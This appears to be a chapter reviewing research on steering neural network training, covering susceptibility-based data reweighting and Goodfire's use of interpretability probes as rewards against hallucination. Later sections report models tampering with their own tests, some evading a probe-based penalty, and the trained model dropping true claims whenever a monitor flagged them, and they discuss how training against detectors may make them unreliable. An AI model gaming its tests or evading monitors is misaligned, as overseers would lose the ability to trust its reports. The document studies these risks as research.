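The pseudoinverse χ† gives the change in the data that comes closest to producing the target. If several changes come equally close, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. Many changes usually tie, because a network with 16 attention heads has 16 coordinates, while the data contain millions of tokens to reweight.

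An invented example with two circuits and two kinds of text, code and tables, shows how much the required change can vary. Let h count changes in multiples of the usual weight, so that 1 doubles a kind of text and −1 removes it. Both kinds affect both circuits:

| | Code | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Circuit B | 0.9 | 1 |

To raise both coordinates by 0.1, developers add about 5% to the weight of each kind of text, since 0.053 × 1.9 is about 0.1. To raise A by 0.1 and lower B by 0.1, they must double the weight of the code and remove the tables entirely. That change is 19 times larger because the circuits respond almost alike, so the effects of adding code and removing tables nearly cancel (1 − 0.9 = 0.1). It also reaches the actuator's limit, as the weight of the tables cannot fall below zero.

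The weakly coupled direction is also the most sensitive to measurement error. If the two entries of 0.9 were really 1.05, doubling the code and removing the tables would lower A by 0.05 and raise B by 0.05, the opposite of what the developers wanted. The same error would barely affect the attempt to raise both circuits, which would produce 0.108 instead of 0.1.

If all four entries were 1, the circuits would always move together, and no choice of weights could raise one while lowering the other. That target lies outside the range of χ, and the pseudoinverse returns no change. For a target that raises A by 0.1 and leaves B alone, it would add 2.5% to each kind of text, which raises both circuits by 0.05. Because the pseudoinverse returns an answer even for an impossible target, developers should multiply that answer by χ to check what it would achieve.

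The equation describes how the posterior shifts once it has adapted to the new data, which control engineers would call a steady-state gain. It does not include time, so it does not predict how many training steps the shift takes.

### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet tested the idea on a language model with 3 million weights. Its only processing layers are two attention layers with eight heads each. Such models develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. For example, after "the cat … the", heads in the first layer help heads in the second find the earlier "the" and copy the word that followed it, "cat".

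They split χ into independent pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern of response across the heads. The second pair links repeated word sequences to the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, where other heads tend to suppress the continuation that the circuit promotes.

The induction direction is much harder to move than the leading one. The leading pair accounts for 95.75% of the variance in the susceptibilities, the induction pair for 2.24% and the fifth pair for 0.24%. Variance grows with the square of the coupling strength, so moving the same distance takes roughly 6.5 times as large a data change along the induction direction as along the leading one, and 20 times as large along the fifth.

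The researchers measured the susceptibilities of a finished model and scored each training token by its position along the induction direction. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens with the strongest induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens without an induction score kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. A token with a weight of 0 still served as context, but the model was not trained to predict it. To save computation, the researchers scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated it to train for about 20,000 steps. They trained four models at each weight.

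| Weight of strongest induction tokens | Formation of the circuit | Induction heads | Variance along the induction direction (one model each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost entirely prevented | almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | normal | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger | more than at weight 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger still | often three | 2.16% |

The researchers tracked the circuit with the prefix matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The score moved in the predicted direction at every weight. The measure in the last column of the table would be a poor sensor for a feedback loop because it drops when the circuit is missing but also drops a little when the circuit is strongest. A controller relying on it could respond to too much of the circuit as if there were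 too little.

The intervention had side effects. On the original data, the models with unmodified weights had the lowest loss, so strengthening the induction circuit did not improve the models overall. Removing the training signal for induction also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

These results show that the direction found through susceptibilities affects the intended circuit. The experiment did not test the predicted size of the change, because the researchers chose the weights 0, 2 and 4 by hand instead of computing them from a target. It also did not show that developers need susceptibilities to select the tokens. A simple text search can find the repeated sequences that induction depends on, and the experiment did not compare the two methods.

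### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment is harder because two mechanisms fit the training data perfectly. The task, from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. Every correctly nested sequence has as many opening as closing brackets, and the training data leave out sequences with equal counts in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by comparing the counts (the Equal-Count rule). Testing on the omitted sequences distinguishes the rules, because Nested rejects them all (accuracy 1) and Equal-Count accepts them all (accuracy 0).

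Since the training loss does not favour either rule, Wang and Murfet targeted λ. Raising it for one rule should make that rule less likely. Their matrix has two rows, χ^N for networks that use Nested and χ^EQ for networks that use Equal-Count, and one column per training sequence. To lower λ for Nested by ε and raise it for Equal-Count by the same amount, the pseudoinverse gives

dh = ε [(a + b) χ^EQ − (b + c) χ^N] / (ac − b²)

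where a and c are the squared lengths of χ^N and χ^EQ, and b is their inner product. If the rows have equal length, this simplifies to ε(χ^EQ − χ^N)/(a − b). Developers should then add the sequences with the largest gap between the two susceptibilities. As the rows become more alike, b approaches a and the required change grows, just as in the example with code and tables.

The researchers measured 1,024 training sequences on 30 existing networks and compared the three networks closest to each rule. Sequences that raised λ mostly for Nested looked correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Those that raised it mostly for Equal-Count were more varied. From these, they picked out a group whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two and whose running count of opening minus closing brackets was mostly below zero, as in "))(())". Both rules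 reject all of these sequences.

They wrote programs to generate many sequences of each type, then built two new training sets. For Almost Nested, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 negative examples with two copies each of 18,300 new sequences. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 negative examples and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. They trained 100 networks on each training set, using ten initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

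| Training set | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | raise it for Nested | rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | raise it for Equal-Count | fell for both, but more for Nested | 0.497 |

With the Almost Nested data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as intended. The researchers had planned for the Almost Equal data to make the Nested rule more common by making Equal-Count more complex. Nested did become more common, but because the data made Nested simpler. The gap between the coefficients still moved in the intended direction, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the prediction was right.

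Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear prediction. Suppose, for example, that a change of size h produces a response of h − 2h². The slope at zero is 1, so a linear model predicts a rise of 0.1 at h = 0.1, where the true rise is 0.08. At h = 0.7 it predicts a rise of 0.7, but the response falls by 0.28. Replacing two thirds of the negative examples is not a small change. Other causes are possible, since the generated sequences only resembled those with the measured gaps, and removing the old examples also changed the data. Making a smaller change first and then measuring λ again would have helped to separate these explanations.

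Almost Nested may have had the larger effect because its sequences are rare. Only about 500 of 100,000 random sequences are Almost Nested, compared with about 3,700 that are Almost Equal. The network presumably learns less from additional examples of a common type.

Even the successful shift towards Nested changed only the odds across many runs, so a developer who trained one network on Almost Equal could still end up with Equal-Count. The method also required trained networks that used each rule, which the researchers identified by testing on the omitted sequences. Anyone who has those sequences could train on some of them instead, which would rule out Equal-Count directly. The experiment is still a valuable proof of principle, because it changed which rule the networks learned using only data on which the rules agree.

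Both experiments are feedforward because the researchers fixed the new data or weights before training began and did not correct them using measurements from the new runs.

### Whether ordinary training follows the posterior

The theory applies to a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a similar optimizer. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis and regard their results as further evidence for it. Levine describes it as a central open problem whether the geometry behind λ predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

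Some theory supports this. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that the random walk of SGLD is pulled towards solutions with more freedom around them, and that the pull becomes very strong near those solutions. But SGLD adds noise of a fixed form, while the noise in SGD comes from the choice of batches. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that one earlier link between SGD and Bayesian inference requires the loss to be parabolic near its minima, which is not true of neural networks.

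The bracket networks suggest that we should not take the formula for the odds literally. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 0.5 in λ would give odds of about 450 to 1 for one rule. Yet on the original data, some networks learned Nested and others learned Equal-Count, depending on the random seed and the order of the data. Either the two coefficients were almost equal, or SGD does not sample solutions in proportion to the posterior. Steering may only require that raising λ for a solution makes SGD less likely to find it.

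### Other networks and larger models

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to choose data for a different task. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. In the training data, a parameter h between 0.35 and 0.6 sets how densely the grids are filled. The susceptibility of the whole loss mostly reflected how far h was from the average of the training data. When they counted only the loss on cells that had to be filled to complete the path, the susceptibilities indicated that sparse grids were better training data.

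Retraining confirmed this. Models learned to form connected paths faster when trained on data that favoured sparse grids, and more slowly on data that favoured dense ones. Simpler measurements, such as the loss or the length of the gradient, did not predict the result as clearly. These findings support using susceptibilities to choose data, provided that researchers know which part of the loss to measure.

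The closest evidence for larger language models comes from *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), which uses a different method, influence functions, to estimate a training example's effect on one attention head. The method compares the gradient of the example's loss with the gradient of a score for the head's behaviour, and uses an approximation of the Hessian to correct for curvature. In Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million weights, Chen, Luo and Pan deleted or duplicated up to 10% of the training examples during the period when induction heads form. Deleting the most influential examples delayed the heads, and duplicating them sped the heads up. Deleting or duplicating random examples had little effect.

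The heads eventually reached similar strength in all these runs. Even when the researchers removed 95% of the examples during a stretch of training, the induction scores kept rising. Models can thus learn induction from so many places in the data that small interventions mainly affect when they learn it. Wang and Murfet's models almost entirely failed to form the circuit because they received no signal from strong induction tokens at any point in training.

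Influential examples often contained repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX code. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model write programs that generate similar text, using patterns found with the 14-million-weight model. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10 to 16% in all four model sizes, measured at the end of the intervention. In the 160-million-weight model, it raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on that model's own influential examples. It may therefore be possible to use a small model to design training data for a larger one. Chen, Luo and Pan also traced influential examples in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain those models to test the examples' effect.

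Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested a related plan on a model with 1.485 billion weights. They used influence scores from a smaller model to find examples that should help form the induction circuit, and moved them into the first 1.2 billion tokens of a run of 100 billion. The ordinary run they compared it with differed only in the order of the examples. After 82 billion tokens, the reordered run matched the ordinary run's final validation performance, and it was still ahead at the end. There was only one full run of each kind, but the new order also did better in three shorter pairs of runs, of 3 billion tokens each. The researchers chose the schedule using pilot runs and fixed it before the long run, so this too is feedforward.

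### What an online version would need

Online patterning uses measurements taken during a training run to adjust that run's data. Wang and Murfet leave it to future work, and none of these later studies attempts it. An online controller would have to sample around the current weights, estimate χ, choose a small change in the data, train for a while and measure again.

Sampling takes a lot of compute. Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, counting a backward pass as three. Training their small language model took about 15 million, a detailed measurement of one saved copy took 40 million, and scoring the tokens for the circuit experiment took 7.7 billion, or about 500 times as much as training. The model trained for 50,000 steps, and on the same hardware a single detailed measurement would take as long as about 130,000 steps, so if training continued during the measurement,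 it would finish before the first result arrived. Pausing training for each measurement would avoid this, but 20 measurements would raise the total compute to about 54 times that of an ordinary run.

A controller for a few circuits and a few kinds of text could measure far fewer tokens. Measurement also takes less compute relative to training as models grow. If the training data grows in proportion to the number of weights, training compute grows with the square of that number, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens and heads grows only linearly. For a model 100 times larger, one detailed measurement would drop from 2.7 times the training compute to about 3% of it. Larger models have more heads to measure, however, so the actual drop would be smaller. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports susceptibility measurements on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, which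 used 16 to 40 H200 graphics processors at a time and took up to five days per model. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities and intervening only during short critical periods.

The sampler needs tuning. For the bracket networks, Wang and Murfet had to use a step size a hundred times smaller than for the language model, because larger steps made the random walk unstable. They compensated with 5,000 samples per walk instead of 300. An online controller would need settings that keep working as the weights change.

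The gain matrix also changes during training, and its entries can even change sign. Hitchcock and colleagues trained another transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles. Early in training, giving more weight to states with strong collisions would have raised the expected loss associated with the attention heads, but this effect reversed as the model learned to handle collisions. A controller that kept using the early measurement would have moved the data in the wrong direction. Timing also mattered in experiments by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. Examples chosen with influence scores from the period when the circuit was forming gave 2.6% lower perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens than examples chosen with scores from the end of training.

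Measuring again doesn't help if the circuit does not exist yet. In the small language model, the heads' responses to repeated text separated only as the induction circuit formed, so before then a controller could learn little from χ about which data would build it. Wang and Murfet avoided this problem by taking the direction from a finished model. An online controller could start with such a direction and correct it with its own measurements once the circuit starts to appear, but someone would first have to train a model in which the circuit had formed.

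## Rewarding a model with a probe on a frozen copy of itself

Wang and Murfet could not correct their data during training, because measuring a circuit took longer than training the network. Reading a probe takes so little computation that developers can do it at every step. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach a language model to hallucinate less, meaning to state fewer falsehoods as fact. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). In a shorter account, also called *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire presents the work as the first concrete demonstration of its plan for closed-loop training.

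### Probes that imitate a fact-checker

A program can grade a Countdown puzzle, but checking a biography takes an expert or a web search, which is too slow and expensive for the millions of answers that reinforcement learning needs. Prasad and colleagues therefore did the checking once and trained probes to predict its results.

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims in these answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% of the claims to be supported and 23% to be unsupported. The rest were left undecided because there was too little evidence or the two checks disagreed.

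Gemma then responded to each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims by maintaining it, retracting it or correcting it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. Only 15% of the corrections repaired the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew what was actually wrong. Retracting is easier because the model only has to identify its error, not also supply the correct fact.

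These labels were used to train four probes on Gemma's activations. The first finds where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates whether the claim is a hallucination. The third and fourth estimate whether Gemini would accept a correction or a retraction, respectively. Given one hallucinated claim and one supported claim, the second probe scored the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time.

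The probes do not look anything up, so they can work only if Gemma's activations already contain information about which claims are sound. Gemma uses this information poorly when it answers in words. In one test, the original model wrote 256 responses to each hallucination that the probes caught. When the probes picked the best response, 34% of the hallucinations were properly corrected or retracted, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own responses in words. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more.

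### One claim on its way through training

One of Gemma's answers included the claim that the baseball player Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, some of them as a coach. Ruth won seven, all as a player. Such a claim goes through five stages in training (the scores below are invented).

1. *Localisation.* A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. For each token, the first probe estimates whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it, and so marks off the words about the 12 titles.
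2. *Classification.* The second probe reads the copy's activations across those words and gives a probability of 0.9 that the claim is a hallucination. The threshold is 0.7, so the pipeline flags the claim.
3. *Response.* In a separate conversation, the model in training learns that a grader has flagged the claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation of the answer. It does this 32 times.
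4. *Reward.* The frozen copy first judges in words whether each response is readable and specific, and whether it does what the model chose to do. The correction or retraction probe then scores the responses that pass.
5. *Update.* As in GRPO, training reinforces the responses that score above the average of the 32.

A correction earns its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns

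0.65 × (probe score − λ)

with the same limits on the part in brackets. The factor 0.65 makes a good correction worth more than a good retraction. The multiplier λ, which starts at zero and cannot exceed 1, keeps the model from settling on the easier skill:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

The target is 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. If 60% of the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 per round. This is integral control, as with the multipliers in the section on penalty weights.

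| Response to the claim about 12 titles | Probe score | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects it to seven, all as a player | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Corrects it to a doubtful number | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retracts the number of titles | 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.455 |
| Retracts something unspecified | not used | 0 | 0 |
| Is unreadable | not used | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A model that is unsure of the number does better to retract when λ = 0, but at λ = 0.2 it does better to attempt a correction, even if the correction has only a 50% chance of being right. The multiplier controls the mix of responses regardless of how much the model knows, so a poorly chosen ratio would reward guessing.

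Each update uses 32,768 responses to 1,024 flagged claims, and training lasts 360 updates. The model writes enough responses for four updates at a time, so the feedback is never more than a few updates old.

### A sensor that weight updates cannot change

RLFR keeps its reward probes from going out of date by computing the reward from the activations of a frozen copy, not those of the model in training. The reward depends on the response's text and the frozen copy's weights, and only the text can change. The same response to the same claim therefore gets the same probe score at step 1 and at step 360.

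Goodfire attributes the protection to the fact that no gradient can flow through the frozen copy. But *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the research, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning never sends a gradient through the reward, even when the probe reads the model in training. Freezing adds protection from drift, which would change the scores of a probe on the model in training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response.

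Even with a frozen copy, the reward can be wrong, because the model still chooses the text and the probe can misjudge text that differs from its labelled examples. Prasad and colleagues therefore keep the probes simple and require responses to pass the written checks. They also add a KL penalty, but they replace its reference model with the current one every 192 updates, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how much it can change in total.

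The loop is closed with respect to the probe's score, because every round measures new responses from the current model. But Gemini did its checking by web search before training began, so the loop is open with respect to the truth. If high-scoring responses became less accurate during the run, only the evaluation afterwards could reveal it.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new questions, using Gemini with web search to judge the answers. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but this figure is for the trained model running with its probes. When the monitoring probes flag a doubtful claim as the model writes, the model generates 32 responses, takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, and inserts the highest-scoring response of that kind into the answer before continuing.

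The original model made 17.5 hallucinations per answer. The trained model made 15.8 without any help, which accounts for 10 of the 58 points. This effect is indirect, because the reward depended only on responses to flagged claims, not on the answers themselves. Inserting corrections into the text lowered the number of hallucinations to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points. The model could no longer build later claims on an error it had already withdrawn, and the corrections may also have made it more careful in general.

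The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves. Of the 9.6 remaining hallucinations, the probes caught about 5.4, and the model properly corrected or retracted 3.1 of those. It also challenged 0.9 true claims per answer, which the researchers subtract from the 3.1. That leaves 7.4 hallucinations, or 42% of the original number.

| Set-up | Model alone | Corrections in the text | Direct fixes | Total reduction |
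|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitoring and inserted corrections | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained model, corrections kept outside the text | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained model, one response per flagged claim | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The same probes and inserted corrections achieve more than half of the reduction on the original model, without any training. Training adds about 27 percentage points. Without the probes, the trained model achieves a 10% reduction.

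The monitor misses many hallucinations. On the trained model with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations (precision), and it caught 56% of all hallucinations (recall). Without inserted corrections, precision was 88% and recall was 61%. A reward based on the model's responses to flagged claims provides no direct training signal about the hallucinations the monitor misses.

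All these figures rely on Gemini, which also labelled the examples for the probes using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to misjudge some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the evaluation will not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

### Side effects and costs

Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. With inserted corrections it made 59.1, so a small part of the reduction in that setting comes from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of answers without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

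Accuracy changed by at most one point on nine of ten standard benchmarks, but on MMLU it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Goodfire reports no degradation, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone would not usually produce a two-point fall. The cause could be a slight loss of knowledge or a change in how the model words its answers. A change in wording is plausible because the same evaluation software gave the original model 23.3% on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8%.

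Inserted corrections can also disrupt an answer. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote partway through its answer that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and withdrawing what it had written. Prasad and colleagues saw such behaviour in about 3% of answers. Each inserted correction becomes part of the model's input, so a wrong one can lead to more.

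The largest saving is in the cost of the reward. For the first 300 updates, Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini for one web search per response would have cost

32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064

The probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818, which is about 90 times less than using Gemini directly. This leaves out the labels, for which Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, ten at a time, and graded about 660,000 responses. Assuming one paid search per request at the same price, the labels cost roughly $60,000. With them included, a single run of RLFR would be five or six times cheaper than using Gemini directly. The factor of 90 applies to later runs that reuse the probes.

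### What changed over 360 updates

The published results include tests of the model at several points during training. The table averages results over three random seeds, with one response per flagged claim and no inserted corrections.

| Update | Hallucinations per answer | Caught by the monitor | Caught and corrected | Caught and retracted | True claims kept when wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
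| 0 | 17.5 | 62% | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 17.5 | 62% | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 17.3 | 62% | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 180 | 16.4 | 62% | 12% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 15.6 | 62% | 13% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 360 | 15.8 | 61% | 17% | 36% | 0.1% |

The correction and retraction columns give shares of the caught hallucinations. The model first learned to retract and later to correct. The share successfully retracted jumped to 50%, fell to 21% and climbed again. A multiplier that reacts late would produce such swings, but these are success rates and do not show how often the model chose each action.

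The last column shows that the trained model almost never stood by a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model did so 37% of the time. The published reward rules include no positive reward for maintaining a claim, so challenging whatever the monitor flags is the better strategy. The reward probes could not detect this fault because all their training examples were responses to claims that were unsupported. The damage is small here because only about one flag in eight is wrong, but the same habit would do more harm with a less precise monitor. Adding true claims to the probes' training data and rewarding the model for defending them should help.

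### The dispute over training on interpretability

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a February 2026 forum discussion of Goodfire's plans, critics argued that training a model on a detector can make the detector unreliable. Goodfire has offered three replies, and the 360 updates of RLFR are relevant to each to a different degree.

Using a frozen copy guarantees that weight updates cannot alter the sensor. There is also good evidence that the model learned the intended behaviour. By Gemini's grading, the share of caught hallucinations that the model handled properly rose from 17% to 52%. But the study does not include a run in which the reward probes read the model in training, so it is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the freezing. The simple probes, the written checks and the task itself may have contributed as much. In this task, a model that is unsure of a fact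 can always earn a reward by honestly retracting it, so good behaviour is easy to find. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the outcome.

Goodfire also says the probes remained accurate. The monitor caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after it. But training never rewarded the model for changing the scores of the monitor's two probes, which only selected claims for the model to respond to. The correction and retraction probes are a stricter test. When they chose among 32 responses from the trained model, 55% of the caught hallucinations were handled properly, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy. So probes trained on the original model still work on the trained model's activations.

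It is less clear how much these probes still contribute. Using them to pick the best of 32 responses raised the original model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but raised the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's responses may be more alike, which leaves less to choose from, or the probes may have become worse at telling its good responses from its bad ones. Gemini's grades for all 32 responses would settle this by showing how often a better response was available.

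The third reply is to use separate tools for training and testing. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire suggests using quick tools such as SAEs during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. The slower tools include activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire concedes that the plan is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run. The tools may also fail together if they all rest on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts.

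RLFR hardly tests this third idea, because its final evaluation used a web search, which does not depend on the model's internals. That works for hallucinations because factual claims can be checked against outside sources. A trait such as deceptive intent can't be checked that way, so the evaluation would have to rely on the tools reserved for testing. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* therefore recommends that developers find out how strongly their training and testing measures are correlated before relying on the testing measures to check the training ones.

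Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a conditional defence of such training in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models and calls the straightforward approach almost certainly a very bad idea. The defence applies to a design modelled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires occupy separate parts and learn in separate ways. A person can feel distress merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to respond to something inside its own model of the world. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what the person wants but does not directly change the beliefs it responds to, so it does not directly make them harder to read.

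The frozen copy has part of this structure, because the reward does not act on the network that the probe reads. But the copy stops learning, whereas beliefs in Byrnes's design keep improving through prediction. If the model picked up new facts during training, it would still be scored using a copy that lacks them. In the model being trained, the same weights hold both what it knows and how it behaves. On February 13, Byrnes added a correction that also applies to RLFR: even with the separation, reward can reinforce bad behaviour that arises by chance and goes undetected. Byrnes expressed no opinion on Goodfire's work in the forum discussion.

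*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research more broadly. It argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody has yet shown that internal measurements are worse proxies than outputs. The post raises more concern about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, although in control theory that is the natural remedy for a sensor that goes out of date. Repeated retraining may teach the model to be hard for probes in general to read, whereas developers can probably still fit a new probe after training with a fixed one. The post treats this as a guess that needs testing. A commenter replied that AI companies will adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it conceals bad behaviour, and that the companies should bear the burden of proof.

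### Reproductions and related results

In July 2026 Goodfire reported that it had reproduced RLFR with Silico, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes as the company's AI agent for machine-learning research. The reproduction is useful but not independent, because Goodfire also invented RLFR.

Another team used a similar design in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) to train groups of AI agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. A critic computes part of the agents' reward from the strength of the signals in a model's attention heads. The team keeps the critic frozen while the agents learn so that the reward function stays fixed, and leaves the problem of updating the critic without destabilising training to future work. This supports the choice of a fixed sensor, though the task and the internal signal are different.

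*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* also describes an experiment on programming problems in which the model could tamper with its own tests. A penalty based on a probe eliminated the cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. The probe worked better than a monitor that was given the true answer, with errors added to lower its accuracy to 90%, so accuracy alone does not determine how useful a sensor is for training. The experimenters suspect that the probe responded to early signs of cheating. They also saw signs that the model was evading the probe in a minority of runs. Other attempts to use probes as rewards have failed, as a later section describes.

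Goodfire has since built probes to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule, and its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents them as real-time monitors. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, the company's founders called their training techniques immature and said that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet. Some critics expect that to change, because the companies that train frontier models are the obvious customers. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

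## Predicting and removing concepts learned from preference data

A probe used as a reward, as in RLFR, scores answers that the model has just written. When the training text already exists, developers can examine what the model would learn from it before training. Goodfire did this with its example of arithmetic in pirate speech, where the gradient strengthens both the arithmetic skill and the pirate style.

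### Why deleting a direction fails

Let g(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at token t, d an SAE feature's direction, and a(t) how active the feature is there. Goodfire's score for the feature is then the average over the text of

a(t) · (d · g(t))

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative score means training would strengthen the feature. A feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero even if training would activate it, so the list can miss concepts the model does not yet use in that context.

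According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still reward the style. Suppose the strength of the style is p + 0.3q, where p is the activation along the pirate direction and q is the activation along another direction that later layers also use, but more weakly. The target strength is 1, the loss is half the squared shortfall, and training adjusts p and q directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Ordinary training then halves the shortfall about every 6 steps. With the gradient along p deleted, training still raises q, so the model still learns the full style, but the shortfall halves only about every 77 steps.

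Removing an "evil" direction from the gradient barely reduced how malicious a language model became during training. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and had another model score its malice from 0 to 100. After one pass through the data, the score was 90.0 with ordinary training and 89.6 when they removed the gradient's component along that direction at every layer. When they forced the component to weaken the trait, the score was 0.5. When they forced it to strengthen the trait, the score was 97.7 even with harmless training data.

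A forced push has no set point, however, so it continues after the trait is gone. When Grant and colleagues pushed for more than one pass, in either direction, the activations moved so far that the model's answers became incoherent.

### How a reward tilts the model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the reward instead of the gradient. Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the original probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is

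Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Now define another distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is smallest when they are equal, so the best model is π*. π* is the original model with every probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt.

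Suppose the original model always answers an arithmetic question correctly, in plain English 90% of the time and in pirate speech 10% of the time. If the pirate answer earns 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the tilted model uses pirate speech 45% of the time.

If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, developers can subtract the unwanted one:

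r′(y) = r(y) − λ s(y)

The score s(y) measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept. When λs is 0.2 for the pirate answer, the two answers get the same reward and pirate speech stays at 10%. When λs is 0.4, pirate speech falls to 1.5%, so the correction can reduce a concept below its original level. A negative λ strengthens a concept. The correction assumes that the concepts are independent. If the pirate score also rises with friendly language, the subtraction makes the model less friendly too.

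### Four places to act

Bhalla and colleagues compare four actuators, which they treat as different ways of explaining a concept away.

| Method | Where it acts | What it does during training |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data | Drops examples or single words that express the concept |
| Inoculation prompting | Input | Adds an instruction that asks for the concept |
| Activation steering | Activations | Adds the concept's direction |
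| Reward shaping | Loss | Subtracts the concept's score |

During training, the added instruction or direction makes pirate answers likely, so the weights need to change less to fit data that favour those answers. Developers remove the instruction or direction after training.

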